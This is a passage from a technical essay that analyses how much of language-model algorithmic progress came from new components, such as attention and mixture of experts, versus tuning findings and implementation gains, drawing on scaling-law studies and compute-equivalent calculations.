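| Early-style transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The two transformers have similar exponents, so six years of changes to components lowered the loss curve without making it much steeper. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent hardly changed the slope either. But the LSTM's loss falls noticeably more slowly than the transformers' as compute grows.

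### Why a gain can grow with compute

Let the loss above the floor be aC^(−α) for the old recipe and bC^(−β) for the new one. The two recipes match when the new one uses C/f, where f is the compute-equivalent gain:

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Rearranging gives

(C/f)^β = (b/a)C^α

and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the power is positive and the gain grows without limit as C increases. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, and the formula becomes f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28.

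| LSTM's compute (FLOPs) | Gain | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 93 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²² | 340 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6, although neither recipe has changed. (The published exponents are rounded, so these values are approximate.)

The gain from the LSTM to the early-style transformer depends on which model's compute the analyst holds fixed. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs for 2023. If the LSTM uses that much compute, the fitted curves for the two models give a gain of about 230. If the transformer does, the gain is about 1,400, because the LSTM would need some 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it. The paper's totals fit the larger figure. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary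 Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, first define the gain at a given loss, which avoids the ambiguity.

Compute-optimal sizing also saves more at larger scales, but for a different reason. The sizing rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gave too much of any additional compute to parameters and too little to text, so it wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting this mistake reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

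Most statistical estimates of algorithmic progress do not allow for such effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that better algorithms shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. It acknowledges that the slope might change instead, but a direct test would need models trained at very different scales, which it leaves to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the usual model misspecified for this reason. That model treats capability as training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As an extreme alternative, the paper describes a case where better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them.

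### The gains at 2023 levels of compute

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and combined them with the sizing formula and the estimate for mixture-of-experts models. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and each change's share of the progress is its share of the total logarithm. The gains of 352, 3.7 and 2.6 have natural logarithms of 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96.

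| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early-style transformer, with the old sizing rule | 352 times | 72% | Invention |
| Compute-optimal sizing | 3.7 times | 16% | Finding |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% | Almost entirely invention |
| All changes | About 3,360 times | 100% | |

On the narrow reading, inventions therefore account for about 84% of the progress that this reconstruction explains, and findings for about 16%. For a comparison that starts with LSTMs, this is strong evidence against the thesis. But a single architecture accounts for most of the total, so the result doesn't support the idea of constant invention either.

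The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations might explain the gap. Even if the whole gap came from findings, counting better data as a finding, findings would make up only about 32% of the 22,000-fold total. But selection bias could have distorted the 22,000-fold estimate, so 32% is not a firm upper limit.

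The share for sizing is uncertain too. Its 3.7-times saving comes from a published scaling law with an exponent of 0.154, which means loss falls much faster with compute than it did in these experiments. On a flatter curve, the same proportional difference in loss corresponds to a larger compute saving. If the early-style transformer's exponent of 0.089 applied, the saving would be nearer 10 times, and sizing would account for about 28% of the total. This conversion is rough because a different curve would also change the best balance between parameters and text. Nobody knows how many developers followed the old rule, either. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later essay, the paper's lead author, Gundlach, suspects that older models may have used their data much less efficiently than the rule implies, in which case the finding would have saved more than 3.7 times.

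Some findings don't show up in the comparison because the LSTM benefits from them too. The LSTM recipe that Gundlach and colleagues started from recommends dropout, which helps to stop a model from memorising a small dataset. On web text, the LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using roughly eight times as much compute. Changing this one setting therefore helped the LSTM about as much as replacing it with a modern transformer did at this scale. The experimenters reasonably turned dropout off to compare the architectures fairly, but as a result the 16% covers only sizing and leaves out what developers learned about tuning.

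The total has changed much more between versions of the paper than the shares have. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930 times, about twice the current figure. It attributes close to 90% of the logarithm of that total to gains that grow with scale, compared with 88% in the current version.

### How the baseline changes the answer

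When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older recipe an analyst uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger modern transformer with mixture of experts each year, without changing the recipe, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's steeper curve produces a bigger gain at larger scales. Its advantage over a transformer without mixture of experts would stay at 2 times. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had discovered nothing.

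This could explain how measured progress remained fast when recipes seemed to change so little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 77 times at 2017 compute levels, and their curves imply an advantage of well over a thousand times at 2023 levels. That increase required no new inventions or discoveries except those needed to build larger models. Byrnes finds it confusing to call such growth algorithmic improvement, because both algorithms stay the same.

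Progress looks much slower at a fixed scale. The paper estimates a gain of about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give hardware over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from a group that studies rapid AI progress, makes a similar comparison using the paper's earlier figures. The gain is 21,400 times along the actual path of growing compute but 155 times for models held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and most of that smaller gain comes from the transformer.

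The choice of baseline also affects the split between findings and inventions. If the comparison starts with an early-style transformer that follows the old sizing rule, the factor of 352 drops out, leaving 3.7 for sizing and 2.6 for everything else. Sizing then accounts for about 58% of the gain on a log scale, which makes a finding the largest source of progress. The claim that language models improved mainly through findings could therefore be true of the years after 2017 but not of the whole period since 2012. The total gain in the shorter comparison is less than tenfold, though, so this version of the thesis concerns much less progress.

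The result also depends heavily on the value assigned to mixture of experts. Forethought argues that a constant twofold saving is too low, citing one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. Both found that the saving grew with compute. If the saving is sevenfold instead of twofold, sizing's contribution since the early-style transformer falls from 58% to 37%, and inventions are ahead again. In the longer comparison, the total rises to nearly 12,000 times, and sizing's share falls from 16% to 14%.

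### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 figures rest on experiments that took three days on eight V100 chips, which were introduced in 2017. By the 6ND approximation, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho objects that the paper extrapolates by five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change with scale. The problem is worse for the LSTM because its curve was fitted over only about one order of magnitude, from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the comparison extends it to around 10²⁵.

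Small errors in the slopes therefore greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The transformer and compute-optimal sizing accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking of the changes is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

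The slopes may be distorted because the models were very small. Every model stores a vector for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, which is 384 units wide, this table holds about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer that defines an LSTM holds little more than one million. The LSTMs also had a single layer at every size, whereas the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Gundlach and colleagues found two-layer LSTMs worse at every size they tried, but that result may not hold with a million times more compute. Slopes measured at this scale have misled researchers before. Small models and a miscount of token-table parameters contributed to the faulty sizing rule of 2020.

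Tuning is another weakness. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better hyperparameters at every size could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Chen and colleagues warn that a recipe will appear to scale worse than it should if its hyperparameters aren't adjusted correctly as the model grows. Some of the 72% credited to the transformer might therefore reflect the lack of research on scaling LSTMs. The sweeps over learning rates reduce this risk, but they didn't cover batch size, initialisation or the many other settings that might need to change with scale.

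Some independent evidence supports the middle of the curve. At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolated advantage of 77 times is close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer from historical data. Sanderson and colleagues estimated an advantage of 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, using the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller of that paper's two transformers outperformed the best previous English-to-German system after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the earlier system. These estimates make a large advantage at that scale believable, but they don't test the further growth to more than a thousand times.

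Newer work suggests that changes within the transformer family can affect the slope. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for each of several architectures and found that making a model deeper during training gave it a steeper curve. Compared with a standard transformer, the saving was 1.55 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs and a projected 2.7 times at 10²⁵. To test the extrapolation, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss matched the prediction. There could be a similar effect in Gundlach's exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Taken literally, the difference between them would roughly double the saving from the later components over seven orders of magnitude, although the paper treats that saving as constant.

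The list of changes is probably incomplete as well. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compares the paper's results with progress in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. For 2019 to 2023, the paper's experiments predict an efficiency gain of 2.85 times, while the contest's rate of improvement implies 6.77 times. Tricks that work only on the contest's model could explain part of the difference, but Gundlach also thinks the paper missed some innovations. It selected historically important changes, which favours those that hold up or improve with scale over those that help at one size and fail at another.

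The experiments all used the same text, so they don't measure the effect of changing the data. They also cover only the period before reinforcement learning on reasoning became a major part of training. Ho notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do. The 84% for inventions therefore applies only to pretraining on fixed text up to 2023. On the broad reading, the experiments may not cover the most important findings.

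### An earlier comparison at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed in 2025 that the largest gains depend on scale. They divided algorithmic advances into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at all scales, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or even do harm in small models. From published results, they estimated that the compute-dependent advances reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent advances saved much less, with a factor of about 1.7 each for LayerNorm and rotary encoding.

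Several of these estimates are loose. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, which uses it, with those for Llama 3.1 405B, which does not. The models also differed in chips, data and many other parts of the recipe. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44-fold saving for rotary encoding in their own ablation.

Sanderson and colleagues trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 updates and recorded how soon each variant reached the baseline's final loss. The results only partly support the proposed division.

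| Added component | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The gains from LayerNorm and rotary encoding shrank sharply when the model roughly doubled in size, which is unexpected for compute-independent advances. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, a variant that saves memory when a model generates text, went from harmful to nearly neutral. But in the larger model, both of these variants reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, which contradicts the reported figures. The runs also stopped long before the models had finished learning, so some of the apparent gain may have come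 from faster progress early in training. Because the experiment tested only two sizes and contains this inconsistency, it is much weaker evidence about scale than Gundlach's fitted curves.

The experiments by Sanderson and colleagues also can't show whether findings or inventions contributed more. Every change they examined is an invention except FlashAttention, which is an implementation gain. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1. The experiments did not test model size, data or tuning, so the large share credited to the transformer is a share of the gains from inventions alone.

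In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the paper's authors, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances and concludes that researchers need large amounts of compute to discover and test them. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, objects that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that experiments at leading laboratories are small only compared with their biggest models. Gundlach's results partly support Davidson, because the transformer's steeper slope was already visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But Gundlach's team knew which architecture to test, while developers of a new one would have to recognise a promising slope among many candidates.

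## New components and what they made possible

The case that progress comes from invention is strongest when no choice of settings for an older network could have produced the same gain. Attention is the main example, because it passes information along a text in a way that an LSTM cannot.

### How recurrence and attention carry information

An LSTM keeps its running summary of the text in a fixed set of numbers called its state. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, write out the rules for a common variant. In simplified form, the update at token t is

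c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) · z_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here c is the stored summary, z is new material from the current token and h is the layer's output. The gates f and o lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates them from the current token and its previous output. The layer keeps the old summary when f is close to 1 and overwrites it when f is close to 0.

Each output depends on the one before, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 sequential steps, and a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once sits mostly idle. Each token's contribution to the summary also fades with distance. If f stays at 0.99, the contribution falls to 37% after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. The training signal travelling back along this path shrinks at the same rate, which makes it hard for the network to learn to use distant text. The state also stays the same size, however long the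 text it summarises.

In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of token t with the key of every token up to t, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

y_t = Σ w_ti · v_i, with w_ti proportional to exp(q_t · k_i)

A token 1,000 places back is as easy to reach as the previous one. No output in the layer depends on another output of the same layer, so during training, when the whole text is known, the chip can calculate all of them together. (When the model writes new text, it still has to produce one token at a time.)

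Attention needs about 8.4 million comparisons for a text of 4,096 tokens, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. The model must also store every key and value while generating text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that at about 32,000 tokens, one ordinary attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model would store 512 MiB, compared with about 1 MiB for a modern recurrent layer.

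Parallel training doesn't raise a compute-equivalent gain, because it doesn't change the number of operations. The transformer's large advantage over LSTMs, which Gundlach and colleagues measured in FLOPs, must therefore come from how well it uses earlier text or from other parts of the network.

### Whether the advantage belongs to attention

Newer recurrent layers such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet drop the nonlinear dependence on the previous output, so a chip can group the updates in any order and run them in parallel. These layers also store a matrix where the LSTM stored a vector, which lets them hold much more information.

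*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared such layers in networks of 410 million parameters. The networks trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, and differed little except in the layer that passes information between tokens. The results below are perplexities on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layer between tokens | Perplexity |
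|---|---|
| Simple recurrent layer | 33.74 |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 25.80 |
| Attention | 23.32 |
| Mamba-2 | 22.93 |
| M²RNN | 22.92 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 22.70 |
| Hybrids with one attention layer in eight | 21.53 to 21.89 |

Three recurrent designs did slightly better than attention, and mixtures did better still. Mishra and colleagues attribute the older networks' weakness mainly to their small states. Their layer, M²RNN, keeps a nonlinear update like the GRU's but stores a matrix, and it matches Mamba-2. Widening the GRU's vector makes its number of weights grow with the square of the width. The matrix state avoids this through a calculation that the GRU doesn't contain, so by the test used here it is an invention rather than a change of setting.

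The GRU's result is also a check on the extrapolation in Gundlach's paper. By the 6ND approximation, these runs used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At that budget, Gundlach's fitted curves put an LSTM's loss about 0.6 above a modern transformer's, whereas the perplexities of the GRU and the transformer imply a gap of about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ, and because this GRU was part of a 24-layer network with modern normalisation and activation functions, while Gundlach's LSTM had a single layer. Still, a discrepancy this large suggests either that much of the transformer's measured gain came from the components around attention, or that the curves exaggerate the gain at this scale. The first explanation would shift credit from one invention to several others, while the second would reduce the share of progress that came from invention.

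Danieli and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. They treated the updates for a whole text as one system of equations, guessed all the states at once and corrected the guesses by Newton's method. Three rounds of correction were enough, and training ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step training. Their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. The solver alone is an implementation gain, since it arrives at the same states. To make the solver practical, however, they stopped the numbers in the state from mixing with one another during the update. They also added convolution and gating layers that the transformer lacked, so the experiment doesn't show that the LSTM of 1997 needed only better settings.

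The largest comparison comes from the developers of xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At every compute budget, from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Llama 2. They attribute this to the recurrent layer needing less compute, which allows a larger model to be trained on the same budget. The comparison somewhat favours xLSTM, because both architectures used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's own. It also measured only loss.

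A model with low loss can still be weak at exact recall. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained small models to look up one entry in a list of stored bits. The transformer stayed nearly perfect, while a purely recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing would give 50%. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports a similar limit in single-layer Mamba models, whose recall depends mainly on the dimensions that set the size of their state. But on tasks that require following a long series of updates, Merrill's recurrent model was nearly perfect and the transformer quickly failed.

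This explains the interest in hybrids. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with matched data and settings. Their hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The fitted curves imply that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond the sizes they trained. In a 7-billion-parameter training run, the hybrid matched the earlier Olmo 3 model's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens (about 1.5 times fewer) and its MMLU score with 49% fewer (about 2.0 times). This run is better evidence than the projected loss advantage at 10²² FLOPs, which has a 95% interval that includes zero. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also fitted lower loss curves for hybrids than for pure attention, and found that seven linear-attention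 layers for each attention layer worked well at large budgets.

Models can therefore reach a low loss without attention, at least up to about 10²³ FLOPs, although attention remains very hard to replace for exact recall. This weakens the claim that one idea made modern language models possible. But it gives little support to the thesis that progress comes mainly from discovering properties of existing methods, because nearly every successful alternative also needed a computation that the LSTM lacked.

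### Mixture-of-experts layers

A transformer has feed-forward layers between its attention layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Ling-mini-beta, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters but uses about 0.85 billion per token.

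Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts with a constant twofold saving, but recent measurements suggest that the saving grows with scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, the Ant Group study behind Ling-mini-beta, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found suitable learning rates and batch sizes separately for mixture-of-experts and ordinary, "dense" models. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, they predicted a saving of more than seven times at 10²². They then trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, and Ling-mini-beta finished with a slightly lower loss. Both models saw far more text than compute-optimal sizing recommends, so the sevenfold ratio could differ for a dense model sized to minimise training compute.

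The gain can also disappear at small scale. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did more than 2,000 training runs, with models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Expert layers never helped when a model used only 10 or 20 million parameters per token, so a researcher who tested them only on models that small would have rejected them. From 50 million upwards, even badly configured versions often beat the dense model. Giving the two smallest models 20 and 5 times more data produced results like those at 50 million, so the threshold seems to depend more on total compute than on model size.

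Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from splitting the layer. They divided a dense layer into pieces and kept every piece active, which made the model worse. The benefit comes from the additional parameters, and the router lets the model have them without a proportional increase in computation.

A new component can leave a lot of tuning for others to do. Once a recipe includes a router, for example, researchers can vary the number and size of the experts, and better choices count as findings about an existing method. Another choice is whether to include shared experts, which run for every token. Tian and colleagues recommend using one, while Li and colleagues found that shared experts gave no benefit and usually did harm.

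### FlashAttention and the cost of moving data

A chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one next to the units that do the arithmetic. A simple program for attention writes the whole table of comparison scores to the slow memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and reads it again to average the values. For 4,096 tokens, the table has nearly 17 million entries per attention head, and a layer has many heads. Moving all these entries to and from the slow memory can take longer than the arithmetic.

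FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, the running total of the weights and a partial average. FlashAttention rescales the totals whenever a later block contains a larger score. It ends with the same weighted average as the simple program, apart from rounding, without ever storing the full table.

This implementation gain leaves the trained model unchanged, but it can still matter a great deal, because researchers learn how models behave with long texts only if training on them is practical.

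### Components that remove obstacles to scale

In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever stops developers from using more compute. On this view, efficiency at a fixed size is the wrong measure of a new component, because the component's value may not show until a model is big enough to hit the obstacle it removes.

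In a plain stack of layers, each layer transforms the whole output of the previous one, so changes in the signal's size multiply. Over 100 layers, a 10% increase per layer enlarges the signal nearly 14,000-fold, while a 10% decrease per layer leaves less than 0.003% of it. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, so the problem appears only at much greater depths. If a plain 100-layer network fails to train at all, no amount of compute lets it match the residual network, and the compute-equivalent gain from residual connections has no finite value.

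Other components remove different obstacles. In grouped-query attention, several queries share one set of keys and values, so the model has less to read from memory for each new token. Millidge credits this and related techniques with increasing context lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. QK norm rescales queries and keys so that their comparison scores don't grow too large. It helps keep large runs stable but hardly changes the loss of a small model, so a small ablation would show a gain of about 1. Expert layers made larger models possible. By Millidge's figures, the largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones have about 10 trillion.

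Patel and Han's experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they cite this argument when they warn readers not to dismiss model improvements because of those results. Gundlach's ablations used even less compute. If Millidge is right, both studies underestimate the contribution of invention, and the error grows with the gap in compute between the experiments and the largest real models.

The argument is plausible for residual connections and grouped-query attention, where the obstacle is easy to calculate. It is harder to test in general, because almost any successful component can be matched with an obstacle afterwards. Millidge concedes that some architecture research is trial and error, and SwiGLU is the usual joking example. Some obstacles can also be overcome without inventing anything. Millidge's earlier post, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), lists careful learning-rate and batch-size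 schedules, better optimisers and reliable infrastructure among the requirements for large runs. A badly chosen learning rate can ruin a large run as thoroughly as a missing component, and correcting it is a finding about an existing method rather than an invention.

### Old ideas in new combinations

Each of these components built on earlier work. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could refer back to the source sentence while producing the translation. In 2017 "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrence and used attention to connect words within each text as well. Residual connections became standard in image recognition after 2015, but the LSTM's summary c already carried information forward by addition, across tokens instead of layers. The parallel method that Mamba uses to combine its updates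 dates from the 1980s.

Expert layers also have a long history. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) traces them through a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues to work by Robert Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Much of the later work made them usable at scale. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) credits GShard with spreading experts across many chips, and Switch Transformer with stable training at a trillion parameters.

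The transformer counts as a new component if the test is what a developer had to change, because a developer with a recurrent translator in 2016 had to replace its central computation. Adding expert layers to a dense transformer also requires changing the computation, even though the idea dates from 1991. A defender of the thesis could fairly say that, historically, the transformer's creators discovered a property of an existing method, namely that attention works without recurrence. But if inventions had to be entirely new to the literature, very few entries in any modern recipe would qualify, and the thesis would be true by definition. The thesis is more informative if it means that developers could have had most of the gain without changing the computation, which is false for the transformer and expert layers.

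### Sorting Barnett's inventory

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Ten of these innovations show how the test works.

| Innovation | Experiments (FLOPs) | Type of gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | Invention | No LSTM setting produces it |
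| DeepSeekMoE | 1.2 × 10²³ | Invention | A dense model has no router |
| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | Invention | Rotates queries and keys according to position |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | Invention | Adds a multiplication inside feed-forward layers |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Invention | Makes queries share keys and values |
| Higher rotary base frequency | 1.0 × 10²² | Finding | Changes one number in the rotary formula |
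| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ | Finding | Changes only model size and amount of text |
| Line-level deduplication | 2.8 × 10²¹ | Finding (broad reading) | Removes repeated lines from the text |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | Implementation gain | Gives the same result with less data movement |
| ZeRO | Negligible | Implementation gain | Divides stored training values among chips |

Whether an advance counts as a new component or a finding about an existing method sometimes depends on the baseline. DeepSeekMoE differs from an earlier mixture-of-experts model mainly in using smaller and more numerous experts, so it is largely a finding relative to that model. Grouped-query attention is a setting in any program that already lets the developer choose how many sets of keys and values to keep.

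Sorting all 36 this way gives 11 inventions, 9 findings and 16 implementation gains. The implementation gains, the largest group by number, are ways to run the same mathematics faster or on more chips. Barnett marks 13 of them as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. The other three use lower-precision arithmetic, which changes the results slightly, so they fit the category less well. On the narrow reading, only three findings remain, because the other six concern tokenizers or training text.

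A simple count gives SwiGLU the same weight as the transformer. Weighting the ten entries by the logarithm of their savings gives a different result. This calculation uses Gundlach's figures for the transformer, compute-optimal sizing, rotary encoding and SwiGLU, a twofold saving for expert layers, and the threefold speed-up that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives as FlashAttention's best case.

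| Method | Inventions | Findings | Implementation gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the ten entries | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Compute saved, starting from an LSTM | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Training time saved, starting from an early transformer | 34% | 36% | 30% |

If expert layers give a sevenfold saving instead of a twofold one, inventions' share of the last row rises to about half. All these shares are rough because the separate gains overlap and expert layers reduce time less than they reduce arithmetic. The shares also leave out grouped-query attention, the higher base frequency, deduplication and ZeRO, which have no comparable figures. That omission matters if Millidge is right about obstacles. Byrnes likewise thinks techniques for long contexts are probably very important but can't say how important.

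Barnett's inventory is biased toward named techniques, because it includes innovations that developers cited, and developers cite named techniques more readily than the learning rates they tried. A count of its entries will therefore miss many findings. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the work, since multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, appears twice.

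Barnett's estimates show how much compute a finding can require. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws used about 2,600 times as much compute as those in the transformer paper. The compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 86-fold between the two papers, which leaves a factor of about 30 that the date doesn't explain. The estimates leave out failed experiments and all earlier research, so the transformer's low figure doesn't include the previous years of work on attention.

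## Older methods given better settings

The measured value of a new component depends on how well researchers set up the old method they compare it with. If a team spends weeks tuning its new method but runs the old one on default settings, the difference in loss combines the new method's own advantage with whatever the old method would have gained from the same tuning. The gain from tuning is a finding about the old method, but it counts toward the new method's measured advantage. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so even small tuning mistakes matter.

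### How a fair test works

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, separated the gain from a new weight decay rule from the gain from better settings. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The usual rule keeps the decay strength constant, while the newer one weakens it as the learning rate falls, so it applies about a quarter less shrinkage over a whole run. When both rules used the same settings, the newer one needed 1.52 times less compute. But those settings made the decay too strong for both rules, and the constant rule suffered more. When Xin tuned each rule separately, the newer one needed only 1.03 times less compute.

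About 90% of the apparent gain therefore came from tuning. The rest seems to be real, since the newer rule did better in all four pairs of repeated runs. This remainder also grew from 10% to 21% of the untuned gap as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. But these models are tiny, and the larger ones had only one run per setting.

A fair test gives each method its own search over settings, with the same budget for the search and the same compute or data for each run. It compares results only at the end of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so an early leader may finish behind. A fair test also covers several model sizes and repeats some runs with different random starting points, to show how large a difference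 chance can produce.

### Language-model architectures

In early 2017, newer recurrent networks seemed to have overtaken the LSTM. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS cell. The RHN applies several processing steps to its state for each word, and the NAS cell won an automated search through thousands of designs. Melis and colleagues gave each network the same number of parameters and let an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, the weight decay, several dropout rates and the share of parameters to spend on word vectors. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625 trials (the paper gives nearly 8,000, apparently from calculating 6⁵ instead of 5⁶).

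The table gives perplexities for networks of about 24 million parameters.

| Network | Earlier result, newspaper text | After tuning, newspaper text | After tuning, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues suspect that it gained the most because the RHN's developers had already tuned their own network more thoroughly, a bias the team considers nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. Most of the LSTM's improvement on newspaper text probably came from discovering better settings, because the earlier LSTM already used the same kind of dropout and shared its input and output word vectors. Those two techniques each improved the tuned network's score by five or six points.

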